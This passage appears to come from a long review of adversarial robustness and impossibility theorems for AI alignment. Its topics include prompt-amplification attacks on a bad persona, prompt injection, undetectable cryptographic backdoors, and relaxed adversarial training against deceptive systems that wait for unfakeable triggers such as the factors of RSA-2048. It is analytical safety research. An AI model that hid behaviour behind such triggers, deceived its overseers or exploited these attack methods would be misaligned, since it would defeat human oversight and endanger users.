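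Even the most robust networks had a ratio of about 250. In a few of their lowest-ratio classes, such as deer at 80, the generated images began to look like the animal. So adversarial training seems to bring a network's categories closer to human ones, but a large gap remains. The evidence from real networks is correlational, and the causal argument depends on a simplified geometric model.

### Language models and longer reasoning

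Summarising earlier work, Zimmerli and colleagues report that larger language models are not consistently harder to attack. For a model of fixed size, extra computing currently helps the attacker more than the defender. But larger models benefit more from defensive training, which may eventually favour the defender.

Another way to use more computing is to let a model reason for longer before it answers. Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested this on two early reasoning models in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025). As the models reasoned for longer, the success rate of many attacks fell towards zero, even without training against those attacks, but there were important exceptions. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) found that longer reasoning makes models less robust when the attacker has access to the intermediate reasoning,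 because a longer chain gives the attacker more opportunities. Longer search also helped KataGo, but did not make it safe from the cyclic attack.

### Changes that fool people too

The images that misled Bartoldson's team were designed to fool a network. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo studied the effect on people more systematically, in experiments that *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes in detail. They adversarially trained image classifiers, then searched for small changes to images that would alter the classifiers' answers. People who saw the altered images for up to 0.8 seconds changed their answers too. Random changes of the same size had no effect on people.

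The largest changes put the altered image a straight-line distance of 30 from the original. Two different ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. Spread evenly over the roughly 150,000 numbers in an image, a distance of 30 changes each number by about 20 of the 255 brightness steps. That is visible, but far less than it would normally take to turn one animal into another. Bartoldson and colleagues note that attacks fool people more easily when the attacked network has had robust training. Attacks on ordinary networks have also fooled people, but only when the viewers had little time to look.

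These results make "correct on every input" harder to define. If the original label remains the right answer, people fail the standard too, though mistaking an altered cat for a dog doesn't show that a person has stopped trying to recognise animals. If human judgement defines the right answer, a network that also answers "dog" is correct. The standard must then specify whether people judge after a 0.8-second glance or a long, careful look, since their answers can differ.

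### The case for optimism and its critics

Davis takes the results of Gaziv and colleagues as a sign that removing adversarial inputs may be feasible. If a robust network responds to images roughly as people do, the smallest change that alters its answer should also alter what the picture looks like to a person. Davis points to similar evidence from Mądry and colleagues, whose robust digit classifier resisted attacks well until the allowed changes became fairly large. The attack then made meaningful changes, such as deleting part of the loop of a 9 to turn it into a 7 or a 4. Davis concludes that adversarial inputs come mostly from fragile features and high-dimensional geometry, and that better methods, perhaps with more computing, can deal with them, but acknowledges that other kinds of attack still work on networks trained this way.

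A defence proposed later in 2024 shows that a network isn't necessarily robust just because the changes that fool it make sense to people. In *Ensemble Everything Everywhere*, Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan had a network process each picture at several resolutions and combined the predictions from its different layers. It scored well under standard attacks, and attempts to fool it produced changes that looked like the target class to people. Zhang and colleagues re-evaluated it a few months later and found that the design had mainly made it harder for standard attacks to find changes that fooled the network. Attacks adapted to the defence reduced its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 62% to 11%.

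Wei Dai, who also writes about AI alignment, raised a more general objection in a comment on Davis's essay. He suspected that adversarial training only treats symptoms, for instance by making a network pay less attention to some fragile features. Another commenter replied that networks stop relying heavily on fine texture as they are scaled up. One very large vision model classifies images by shape in 87% of cases where shape and texture conflict, compared with 96% for people. Dai wondered whether scale itself was responsible, since researchers had also been trying to correct the bias toward texture, and he found it worrying that the improvement had taken a decade or more.

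Another commenter doubted that many important categories have boundaries a robust classifier could learn. For example, a tiny change to a business plan can sometimes decide whether the business succeeds. This rarely matters for ordinary plans, but it does when an adversary chooses the plan. Davis answered that there is still a function from plans to profits, and that the problem is the tools used to approximate it. Davis seems right that a correct answer exists, but that doesn't help much if learning the function would take an unrealistic number of examples.

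### Whether human values have adversarial inputs

Dai worries mainly about using adversarial training to teach an AI system what is good. The method requires a limit on what the adversary may do and a correct label for every input it produces. For images, researchers assume that a slightly altered picture of a cat still shows a cat. But if the adversary is a very capable AI system looking for ways to rearrange the world, Dai sees no natural limit on the situations it might come up with, and no reason to think that a situation close to a good one is also good.

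The trainers could ask people to judge each new situation. That would be slow and expensive, and Dai adds that people's values may have adversarial inputs too. Gaziv and colleagues tested only perception, so their results are at most suggestive about values. Still, if some situations or arguments would lead people to approve of something terrible, a system trained to match human judgement on every input would learn to approve of it too.

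Such errors would also be harder to recognise than errors about pictures. Someone who doubts what an altered photograph of a cat shows can look at the real cat. When an argument changes someone's view of what is good, there may be nothing to check the new view against, so it can be hard to tell whether the person has been misled or has learned something. Dai therefore thinks the solution has to go beyond adversarial training and would require "solving metaphilosophy", roughly, working out what makes philosophical reasoning correct and then using the answer to find and fix the adversarial inputs in human values.

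## Impossibility arguments from probability, logic and cryptography

More data and larger networks have made adversarial inputs rarer but have not eliminated them, and no experiment can show that a future system won't do better. Several researchers have therefore looked for proofs that hold at any scale. The geometric theorems of 2018 relied on how inputs are distributed in space. Other proofs rely on probabilities that never reach zero, the limits of computation, the continuity of a defence, or codes that nobody can break in a reasonable time.

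### How a prompt can amplify a rare behaviour

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a language model as a mixture of a badly behaved source of text, $P_-$, and a well-behaved one, $P_+$. The model's probability of producing a text $s$ is

$$P(s)=\alpha P_-(s)+(1-\alpha)P_+(s),$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight of the bad source before anyone has entered a prompt. By Bayes' rule, its weight after a prompt $s$ is

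$$w(s)=\frac{\alpha P_-(s)}{\alpha P_-(s)+(1-\alpha)P_+(s)}.$$

Suppose $\alpha$ is one in a million, and an attacker writes sentences that are each 20 times as likely to come from the bad source as from the good one. Each sentence multiplies the odds of the bad source by 20. The bad source's weight is about 14% after four sentences, 76% after five and 98% after six, at which point the model continues almost entirely as the bad source would. If training had reduced $\alpha$ to one in a trillion, the attacker would need ten sentences instead of five to raise that weight above 50%.

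The theorem scores behaviour from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). It assumes that the bad source's average score is at most some negative number $\gamma$ after every possible prompt. It also assumes that each further sentence from the bad source favours that source over the good one by a factor whose logarithm is on average more than $\beta$. Some prompt of about

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\log\frac{1}{\alpha}+\log\frac{1}{\epsilon}+\log 4\Big)$$

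sentences then brings the model's average score below $\gamma+\epsilon$. With $\alpha$ at one in a million, $\beta=\log 20$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, that is six sentences. The proof takes the prompt from the bad source itself, so evidence for that source builds up with every sentence.

Wolf and colleagues summarise this as a result about any behaviour with a non-zero probability, but the theorem also depends on the premise that the model contains something like a persistent bad persona, which a prompt can select. If a model instead writes a harmful sentence with a probability of one in a million, whatever came before, no prompt can raise that probability. Such a model doesn't satisfy the theorem's assumptions, because its probability of writing $n$ harmful sentences in a row is $10^{-6n}$, which eventually falls below any fixed $\alpha$.

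Real models seem to contain something similar. Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of the chat model Llama 2 13B to be disagreeable and fed its sentences to the original model. The original began to behave like the copy after about three sentences, close to what the formula predicts. The copy is only a stand-in for a component of the original, because nobody knows how to extract a model's actual components.

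Some common defences make the attacker's prompt longer without preventing the attack. If the developer puts instructions about good behaviour at the start, the prompt length at which the theorem guarantees a successful attack grows in proportion to the length of those instructions. If the developer samples 1,000 answers and picks the best-behaved one, the prompt length needed for that guarantee rises by $(\log 1000)/\beta$, or 2.3 sentences in the example. The theorem assumes that the model's weights and internal workings stay fixed during use, and Wolf and colleagues suggest that methods which steer the model's internal activity might avoid the problem.

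They also suggest that limiting prompt length could protect a model in theory. In the example, ten sentences multiply the odds by about 10<sup>13</sup>, so a ten-sentence limit would help only if $\alpha$ were well below 10<sup>−13</sup>. They estimate that for Llama models $\alpha$ is between roughly 10<sup>−13</sup> and 10<sup>−8</sup> and $\beta$ is between 5 and 20. At those values, one to six sentences may be enough to reach even odds, so a limit short enough to protect the model would leave it nearly useless.

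The formula also gives only a sufficient length for an attack, so a shorter prompt might work. To guarantee safety, a developer would need a cap $r$ on how strongly any single sentence can favour the bad source. The odds after $L$ sentences would then be at most $r^L\alpha/(1-\alpha)$. But a single sentence containing a password that only the bad source would ever write could exceed any plausible cap.

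### Outputs that training leaves possible

Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, start from a simpler property. They call alignment training support-preserving if every answer $y$ that was possible for a prompt $x$ before training is still possible afterwards:

$$P_{\text{before}}(y\mid x)>0\;\Rightarrow\;P_{\text{after}}(y\mid x)>0.$$

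Their main theorem is that if harmful answers had a positive total probability before such training, they still have one afterwards. This follows almost directly from the definition, because training in effect multiplies the probability of each harmful answer by some positive number, so the total stays positive.

The definition fits most existing language models, which convert scores into probabilities with a formula that never gives exactly zero. But developers can prevent a model from choosing very unlikely words when it generates text, and the theorem does not apply when they do. The theorem also gives no useful lower limit on the remaining probability, which could be positive but so small (10<sup>−40</sup>, for example) that nobody would ever see the event happen.

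Dutt and colleagues also argue that a filter around the model can't reduce harm to zero if it can sample only a limited number of answers. This is too strong in general, since a filter that always returned the same refusal would do no harm. The claim makes more sense for filters that must choose one of the model's own answers. If each of $q$ answers is independently harmful with probability $p$, the probability that such a filter has no safe answer to choose is $p^q$.

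In experiments by Dutt and colleagues, a filter reduced the rate of harmful answers from the 120-billion-parameter model Nemotron-3-Super from 24% with one sample to 9% with 64. If every answer to every prompt had an independent 24% chance of being harmful, the chance of all 64 answers being harmful would be about 10<sup>−40</sup>. So the 9% must come from something else, such as harmful answers that the filter doesn't recognise or prompts that nearly always produce harmful ones. Both the filter and the measure of harm relied on simple rules such as keyword matching, and Dutt and colleagues caution that the measured rates are not definitive lower bounds.

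### Rice's theorem and systems built to be safe

Some arguments that alignment is impossible use results about what computers can't decide. Rice's theorem, from the 1950s, shows that no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will ever print a certain forbidden sentence. For any program $M$ and input $w$, we could write a new program that runs $M$ on $w$, discards its output and then prints the forbidden sentence. The new program prints the sentence exactly when $M$ finishes on $w$, so the checker could tell whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this, so no such checker exists.

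The theorem rules out a single checker that works for all programs, including programs that may run forever, but it's still possible to prove that a particular program is safe. For example, a program that only prints "hello" never prints the forbidden sentence. Melo and colleagues therefore argue in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025) that developers should build systems from components with proven properties, and make sure the systems always stop, instead of trying to check arbitrary systems afterwards. The graph networks of Rodionov and Prokhorenkova are a small example, since their design reduces the proof to a finite list of transitions.

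Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to a fixed language model whose prompts and answers are limited in length. Such a model always stops and has finitely many possible inputs, so in principle a computer could test them all. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are 10<sup>5,000</sup> prompts of 1,000 tokens, so the obstacle is the amount of computation needed, not undecidability.

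### An argument from incompleteness

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) uses a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem proved by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, which concerns the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. A string of a million zeros has a very short program, while a typical random string has none much shorter than itself. Chaitin showed that for any sound proof system (one that proves only true statements), there is a length L such that the system can't prove that any particular string's shortest program is longer than L.

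Vassilev first argues that a policy must forbid infinitely many prompts. If it forbade only finitely many, one could take the longest and put a harmless request about the weather in front of it, with an instruction to ignore that request. This would produce a longer forbidden prompt, which is a contradiction. The argument is reasonable if the policy judges what a prompt asks for and prompts can have any length. It is less convincing as a claim about successful attacks, because the added text can change a model's response.

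Consider the statement "every program that outputs $x$ is longer than $n$ bits". Only finitely many programs have $n$ bits or fewer, so the statement is true of some forbidden prompt $x$. A program could search through all prompts and all proofs until it finds a proof of the statement for some forbidden prompt, and then output that prompt. The program's length is fixed except for the number $n$, which takes few bits to write down (a million takes only 20). If $n$ is large enough, the program is shorter than $n$ bits, so it would output a prompt that had been proved to have no program that short. No such proof can therefore exist for large enough $n$.

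This is valid as an argument about proofs, but it doesn't support Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. The unprovable statement is about the length of a prompt's shortest description, which has nothing to do with whether the prompt is harmful, and a filter never needs to prove it. A filter that blocks every prompt lets no attack through, yet the statement is just as unprovable for that filter. The infinite number of forbidden prompts isn't a problem either, because one finite rule, such as "block anything that contains this word", covers infinitely many prompts.

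Vassilev also gives a version for real systems, which limit prompt length. In one of its two cases, short programs can output every forbidden prompt, so the statement is false for all of those prompts. Vassilev counts the lack of a proof as satisfying the theorem, but a sound checker's inability to prove a false statement isn't a limitation. The other case repeats the earlier argument and has the same gap. Vassilev's practical advice, to keep searching for new attacks and updating the policy, is sensible but doesn't depend on the theorem.

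### Continuous rewriting of prompts

In *The Defense Trilemma*, Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) consider a defence that rewrites each prompt before the model receives it. Let $f(x)$ measure how badly the model behaves on prompt $x$, and call a prompt safe if $f(x)$ is below a threshold $\tau$. The defence $D$ should leave safe prompts alone and make every prompt safe:

$$D(x)=x\ \text{ whenever } f(x)<\tau,\qquad f(D(x))<\tau\ \text{ for every } x.$$

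They prove that no continuous $D$ can do both if $f$ is continuous and the space of prompts is connected (all in one piece) and contains both safe and unsafe prompts. A function is continuous if small enough changes to a prompt produce only small changes in the result.

The proof is easy to follow if prompts are numbers from 0 to 1, $f(x)=x$ and the threshold is 0.5. The defence leaves 0.4, 0.49 and 0.499 unchanged, which are below the threshold. By continuity it must also leave 0.5 unchanged, but 0.5 is not below the threshold. In any connected space, the safe region has an edge like this, and the defence must leave some of the points on it unchanged.

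Bhatt and colleagues had a computer check the proofs, so whether the theorem matters depends on its premises. The basic theorem guarantees only that a prompt exists exactly at the threshold, and they acknowledge that this is harmless if behaviour at that level is acceptable. A stronger version shows that a whole region stays unsafe, but only if the model's behaviour worsens quickly in one direction while the defence changes it only slowly.

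Continuity is the most doubtful premise, because real text is discrete and ordinary filters make abrupt decisions. In the example, a defence that sends every number from 0.5 upwards to 0 satisfies both conditions. For finite sets of prompts, Bhatt and colleagues prove only that a complete defence that leaves safe prompts alone must send two different prompts to the same result. The model then receives less information about the original prompt, but a filter that replaces attacks with a harmless message is meant to work this way.

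Bhatt and colleagues' tests include discontinuous defences. They scored GPT-3.5 Turbo on 82 kinds of prompt, arranged on a grid by how indirect each request was and how much authority it claimed. With no defence, 66 of the 82 were unsafe. A defence that could move a prompt by one grid step left 55 unsafe, and one that could move it by eight steps left none. They state that the theorem doesn't cover discontinuous defences, safety training, changes to the model's design, output filters or human review.

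### Instructions and data in one network

A related problem is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads for a user, such as a web page. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that perfect prevention is impossible in the usual kind of language model. Their standard is that rewriting untrusted text without changing its meaning must never change the model's decisions about refusing, using tools or storing information. For trusted instructions $s$ and untrusted texts $u$ and $u'$ with the same meaning, the decisions must satisfy

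$$\text{decision}(s,u)=\text{decision}(s,u').$$

The argument has three parts. A word gets the same initial representation whether it comes from the developer's instructions or from a web page. If $\mathrm{TV}$ is the total variation distance between the representations of trusted and untrusted text (0 if their distributions are identical, 1 if they never overlap), even the best guess about where a representation came from is wrong with probability

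$$\tfrac12(1-\mathrm{TV}).$$

At a distance of 0.9, that is 5% of the time. Second, untrusted text affects the same internal computation that produces the model's decisions. Finally, there are endless ways to rewrite a text without changing its meaning, and training covers only finitely many of them.

The conclusion depends on the last part of the proof, which supports less than Pant and colleagues claim. Correct decisions on finitely many versions don't guarantee correct decisions on the rest, but the proof wrongly infers from this that the model must get some of the rest wrong. A model that refuses every request is useless, but it meets the standard. The squaring network that separated two spheres also learned from finitely many examples, and a check of its coefficients showed that it was right on infinitely many other points. So the theorem rules out a guarantee based on training results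 alone, but it doesn't rule out a network that meets the standard or a separate proof that it does.

Existing models violate the standard, since attackers have found meaningless strings of text that turn refusals into compliance. In a small test by Pant and colleagues, two models resisted all five injection techniques, although the injected text sometimes changed the length or wording of their answers. Pant and colleagues don't consider other defences worthless, and their theorem doesn't apply to designs that enforce a separation, for instance by letting an external program control permission to use tools or by marking each word's origin in a way users can't forge.

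### Failures hidden behind a secret key

Cryptography gives a stronger result about failures that nobody can find. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval network. A dishonest company could plant a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that changes the network's answer when an input contains a secret pattern. It could then sell customers tiny changes to their applications that guarantee approval, such as changing the requested amount by a few cents.

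Their first construction uses digital signatures. Someone with a secret key can sign any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody can feasibly forge one without the secret key. The company adds a signature check that runs alongside the original network. The check treats one part of the input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the check overrides the network's answer. Otherwise it does nothing.

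Without the secret key, no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the altered network differs from the original. An efficient algorithm is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Adversarial training can't remove such a failure because it must first find an input that triggers it. The theorem relies on the standard but unproven assumption that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

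In this construction, someone who reads the network's weights might notice the signature check. A second construction avoids this for a simple network with one hidden layer, whose first-layer weights are random numbers. The company follows the agreed training procedure exactly but chooses those numbers so that adding a secret vector to any input reverses the network's answer. If certain problems about grids of points in many dimensions are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient test can tell the altered network from an unaltered one, even with access to all the weights and training data.

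This creates a problem for anyone who wants to certify that a network has no adversarial inputs. Even if an ideal training method produced networks without them, a dishonest trainer could build a network in which every input has an adversarial version close by, and no efficient test of its answers could distinguish it from an ideal one. For the networks in the second construction, reading the weights wouldn't reveal the difference either.

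Someone built these systems on purpose, and the proofs don't show that honest training produces anything similar. Goldwasser and colleagues also describe partial remedies. A trainer could prove that they followed the procedure and used genuinely random numbers. A user could average the network's answers over slightly noisy copies of each input, which disables any backdoor that relies on changes well below a chosen size, even if the user hasn't detected it. But more noise makes the network less accurate, and a trainer who knows the chosen size can plan for larger changes.

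As Dutt and colleagues describe, Ball and colleagues (2025) proved under cryptographic assumptions that no efficient filter outside a model can separate harmful inputs from harmless ones in every case.

### When a defender can catch the failure

A defender may not need to find a backdoor in advance if they can recognise the input that triggers it when it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs $\mathcal{D}$ and an original function $f$. Chance then picks the trigger $x^*$ from $\mathcal{D}$, and the attacker chooses an altered function $f^*$ with

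$$\Pr_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[f^*(x)\neq f(x)\big]\le\varepsilon,\qquad f^*(x^*)\neq f(x^*).$$

The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and must decide which. The random choice of trigger is crucial because, if the attacker could choose it, the original and altered functions could swap roles and the defender could only guess.

If the defender has unlimited computing power, the answer depends on the VC dimension $d$ of the class of functions that the attacker may use. This is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible combination of labels. The defender's best chance of winning is

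$$\max\!\big(\tfrac12,\;1-\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\big),$$

where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. Detection is therefore reliable when $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/d$, and can be no better than guessing when it is much larger.

The defender predicts what the answer on the suspicious input should have been. Suppose $d$ is 1,000 and $\varepsilon$ is one in a million. The defender labels 100,000 random inputs with the function they received and uses them to predict the suspicious input's label. The chance that the sample includes any input where $f$ and $f^*$ differ is at most 10%, and if it includes none, the prediction is wrong at most 1% of the time on average. The defender repeats this with new samples and takes a majority vote, which nearly eliminates the 10% risk. If the vote disagrees with the function's actual answer, the defender rejects the input.

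When computing power is limited, whether an efficient defence exists depends on the class of functions being defended. If an efficient algorithm can learn a class from examples, an efficient defender can also protect it. Some classes are easier to defend than to learn. For example, if all inputs are equally likely, a defender can protect decision trees of moderate size in the time it takes to run one tree. But under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence works for the class of all circuits of moderate size. The proof uses obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that its code doesn't reveal which of several equivalent versions it came from. Large neural networks can represent such circuits, so under the same assumptions no efficient defence works for every possible network, although one may work for the networks that training produces.

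*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives some reason for optimism about training when an attacker can influence a network only through the labels of its training examples. If training installs the attacker's secret rule, then training is an efficient way to learn that rule, and a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it by repeating the training. A rule that is too hard to learn from examples therefore can't get into the network this way. In Kaneko's experiments on four language models, the attacker and the defender either both succeeded or both did no better than chance.

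However, the defender needs examples that trigger the backdoor, which may be very hard to obtain. Kaneko's proof also doesn't cover an attacker who edits the weights directly or tampers with the random numbers, as in the constructions of Goldwasser and colleagues.

| Result | Systems it concerns | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf and colleagues | Fixed models with a persistent bad component that prompts can select | Safety against prompts of every length | Models without such a component; steering during use; very short prompts |
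| Dutt and colleagues | Models whose training leaves every output possible | A harm probability of exactly zero from such training | Negligible probabilities; cut-offs; fixed refusals |
| Rice's theorem | All programs taken together | One checker that is right about every program | Proofs about particular systems; systems built to be provable |
| Vassilev | Any sound proof checker | Some proofs about the shortest description of a prompt | Whether a filter can block every harmful prompt |
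| Bhatt and colleagues | Continuous rewriting of prompts in a connected space | Making every prompt safe while leaving safe ones unchanged | Abrupt filters; output checks; safety training |
| Pant and colleagues | Models that process instructions and data together | A guarantee based only on finite training | Separate proofs; designs that enforce a separation |
| Goldwasser and colleagues | Networks that a dishonest trainer has constructed | An efficient test that finds every backdoor | Honest or verified training; smoothing with noise |
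| Christiano and colleagues | Classes of functions with a randomly chosen trigger | An efficient defence for all circuits of moderate size | Efficient defences for learnable classes and some others |
| Kaneko | Networks that an attacker influences only through labels | A rule that training can install but a defender with enough examples can't recover | Edited weights; tampered random numbers; a shortage of examples |

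## Requiring only acceptable behaviour: relaxed adversarial training

Some properties can hold on every input even if full agreement with a training objective can't. For example, a model that refuses every request is always harmless. Building on this, Paul Christiano proposed in 2018 that developers aim for a system that performs well on average and never fails in a particularly bad way, rather than one that always acts as well as possible.

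### Malign and benign failures

Christiano distinguishes benign failures from malign ones. In a benign failure, the system meets a situation it can't handle and performs poorly. It may behave erratically or serve an outside attacker, as a computer with a security hole might. In a malign failure, the system competently pursues an unintended goal. Christiano thinks it is neither necessary nor possible to eliminate benign failures in the worst case, but hopes that developers can eliminate malign ones.

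KataGo's failure to detect that its ring of stones is about to be captured is benign in this sense. A jailbroken model that explains how to make a weapon has also failed benignly by this definition, because it serves the attacker rather than a goal of its own, but its developers would still want to rule that out. Christiano accepts that benign failures can be catastrophic when the stakes are high, as human incompetence can be.

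The distinction is also less clear for systems that optimise hard. Suppose a system predicts what people want and then searches all available strategies for the one that best satisfies the prediction. If the prediction is slightly wrong, the search will tend to find strategies that exploit the error, so a simple mistake leads the system to pursue the wrong thing skilfully. Christiano hopes the distinction will be clearer for corrigible systems, which let people correct them, but calls this highly speculative.

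Evan Hubinger's post *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* develops the proposal in detail, using the broader idea of acceptable behaviour. Following Christiano, it sets two conditions for a standard of acceptability instead of listing what is acceptable. First, if a system always behaves acceptably and also earns a high reward on average, its developers should be satisfied with it. Second, requiring acceptable behaviour on every input shouldn't make a hard problem much harder. Honest mistakes and failing to do anything interesting both count as acceptable. The standard might include corrigibility or never deceiving anyone.

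Meeting one of the two conditions makes the other harder to meet. A standard such as "never print the word 'bomb'" is easy to enforce but far too weak to satisfy the first condition, while enforcing "always take the best action" would satisfy it but is as hard as the original problem. The proposal needs a standard between these two, and nobody has shown that one exists for very capable systems.

A weaker standard might still hold on every input. The maze agent can go to a door, go to a vase, stay put, or open a red valve that floods the building. It has to recognise doors in any colour and any light to take the best action every time, but it can avoid flooding the building by leaving the valve alone whenever it has any doubt. An adversarial input that makes it mistake a vase for a door doesn't violate this weaker standard. The attacker would have to cause a more specific error, by making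 the agent confident that opening the valve is harmless. However, attacks on image classifiers show that networks can be confidently wrong.

This reasoning depends on having a safe default. A robot that stops halfway through an operation may kill the patient, so a standard for surgical robots can't treat inaction as always acceptable.

### Failures that a search can't reach

The obvious way to enforce acceptable behaviour is ordinary adversarial training, with the adversary searching for unacceptable behaviour. Christiano's main worry is that the search will miss failures that later occur in use. Suppose it takes $2^N$ seconds to find the $N$th failure. A one-year search finds 24 failures, and a thousand-year search finds only 34. If a million copies of the system are then used for a year, and each second of use is as revealing as a second of searching, they will encounter 44.

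Some failures cannot be found by any feasible search. Christiano's example uses RSA-2048, a published 2,048-bit number that is the product of two large unknown primes. Suppose a system behaves well unless its input contains these primes, which it can check by multiplying. The adversary may understand this rule perfectly and still be unable to write an input that triggers the bad behaviour. If someone publishes the primes after the system is released, inputs containing them could then make it behave badly. The signature-based backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues work on the same principle.

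RSA-2048 should remain unfactored for a while. PostQuantum.com (September 2026), in "RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260", reported that the public record for factoring RSA numbers had reached 896 bits. Factoring a 2,048-bit number would take tens of billions of times as much work, by the usual estimate for the best known method on ordinary computers.

Another of Hubinger's examples is a system that misbehaves when its input contains a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. At the time, an adversary couldn't show that such an input existed, whereas RSA-2048 was known to have factors. In November 2026, AI helped to prove the hypothesis. A system trained in 2025 with this trigger could have passed every test its developers were able to run, and would now misbehave for anyone who pasted in the proof.

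Hubinger also mentions a future date as a trigger. A system that only checks for the date is easy to catch, because an adversary can write "2030" in a prompt. A system that looks for detailed news from 2030 is much harder to fool, since nobody can yet write that news convincingly.

These examples are contrived, and ordinary training is unlikely to produce a check for the factors of RSA-2048. Hubinger is concerned about deceptive systems, which behave well in training only so that they can pursue a different aim later. Such a system would look for evidence that training is over, and the most reliable evidence is something its trainers can't fake. Any condition that is easier to recognise than to produce could provide that evidence.

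### Descriptions in place of inputs

Christiano's solution, relaxed adversarial training, is to make the adversary's job easier. The adversary may supply a pseudo-input instead of an actual input. A pseudo-input is a description that narrows down the possible inputs, such as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". An overseer then studies the system and judges how it would behave on an input that fits the description. This doesn't require anyone to factor RSA-2048, though someone still has to notice that the system checks for the factors.

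The set of allowed descriptions must satisfy two conditions. It must be feasible for a system to behave acceptably on all of them, and if the system behaves unacceptably on any, the adversary must be able to find one easily. Allowing only complete, real inputs would violate the second condition because of triggers like RSA-2048. Allowing every description would violate the first, because an adversary could propose "inputs that would make the system want to kill everyone". Every system fails on that description by definition, even if no such input exists for it.

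Hubinger's formal version starts with a system $M$ and an amplified version of it, such as a person who can consult $M$ as often as they like. The adversary uses the amplified version to produce a description $\alpha$ on which $M$ is especially likely to behave unacceptably. In the simplest scheme, the amplified version then answers yes or no to whether $M$ is unacceptable on $\alpha$, and training penalises $M$ if the answer is yes.

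That scheme treats a bizarre description as seriously as a common one, and it relies on someone having ruled out the unfair descriptions. Hubinger therefore replaces the verdict with a product of two probabilities:

$$L_M=P_M\big(\alpha(x)\mid x\sim\text{deploy}\big)\times P_M\big(C(M,x)\mid \alpha(x),\;x\sim\text{deploy}\big).$$

Here $x$ is an input the system receives in use, $\alpha(x)$ means that $x$ fits the description, and $C(M,x)$ means that $M$ behaves unacceptably on $x$. $P_M$ is the amplified version's estimate of a probability. The first factor is the chance that an input in use fits the description, and the second is the chance that the system behaves unacceptably on an input that fits it.

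The first factor deals with the unfair descriptions. If no input could make the system want to kill everyone, the chance of meeting such an input is 0, so the penalty is also 0.

Suppose that 20% of the prompts a system meets contain computer code, and it behaves unacceptably on 1% of these. One prompt in 10,000 contains no code but does contain a certain password, and the system always behaves unacceptably on those. It never does so otherwise. The two descriptions give

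$$0.2\times 0.01=0.002,\qquad 0.0001\times 1=0.0001.$$

The descriptions don't overlap, so the true risk per prompt is 0.0021. An adversary that must pick one of them picks the code prompts, giving a penalty of 0.002, which slightly understates the risk and leaves out the password. But if training lowers the failure rate on code prompts below 0.05%, their contribution to the risk falls below 0.0001, and the password becomes the adversary's best choice.

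An adversary allowed to combine descriptions can do better. "A prompt that contains code or the password" fits 20.01% of prompts, and the system fails on about 1.05% of those prompts. The product is 0.0021, which equals the true risk.

This example also shows an error in a footnote to Hubinger's post, which says that the approximation is exact if and only if some description fits every input on which the system fails and no others. A reader pointed out that the "only if" part is wrong. The combined description also fits many prompts that the system handles well, and the result is still exact. Exactness requires only that the description with the highest product cover every failure that has any chance of occurring.

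"Any input at all" meets this condition too, so the overseer could estimate the overall chance of unacceptable behaviour without an adversary. Hubinger gives two reasons for keeping the adversary. A specific description contains information that makes the estimate easier to check, and developers can train the adversary directly by rewarding it for descriptions on which failure is likely. In the example, the problem is much easier to notice after someone has suggested looking for a password.

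### What the overseer would have to know

For the penalty to work, the risk must really be low whenever the overseer estimates that it is low. If a system is dangerous, the adversary must be able to find, without too much trouble, a description that convinces the overseer of the danger. Training must also be able to find a good system that the overseer can confirm is good.

Hubinger considers the last requirement the most critical. The overseer should be very uncertain about any system it doesn't understand, so that a dangerous system can't pass just by being opaque. An opaque system therefore fails even if it is safe. To pass, a system has to be acceptable and useful, and also transparent enough for the overseer to see why it is acceptable. Nobody can do this yet for a large language model, and the cryptographic results on hidden backdoors suggest that for some networks it may be infeasible.

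Christiano gives a reason to expect malign failures to be easier to see than other failures. A malign failure requires intelligent behaviour, and a part of a network becomes intelligent only through being used on training data. The parts that would drive a malign failure must therefore already be active during training, where an overseer can study them. A component that is never active in training may cause erratic behaviour later, but it is unlikely to carry out a clever plan. This argument applies to networks produced by gradient descent, but not to a backdoor that someone has inserted by hand.

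Hubinger also discusses dividing a network into a model of the world, a search procedure and an objective. The overseer would then need to confirm that the objective is right, but would only need to check that the other two parts don't favour any particular aim. At least one reader doubted that capable systems will divide so neatly. The chess network whose later layers override its look-ahead is some evidence for that doubt.

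The overseer is also built from the system it oversees, so a malign system could produce a malign overseer. Hubinger suggests using an older, trusted version of the system as the overseer. Suppose a new version needs at least 1,000 training steps before it can fool the old one. The old version then inspects the new one after 999 steps. If it finds unacceptable behaviour, it checks the version from halfway back and keeps halving the interval until it finds where the behaviour began, which takes about ten checks. Training can then restart from just before that point. However, nobody knows how to measure how many steps a new version needs before it can fool the old one.

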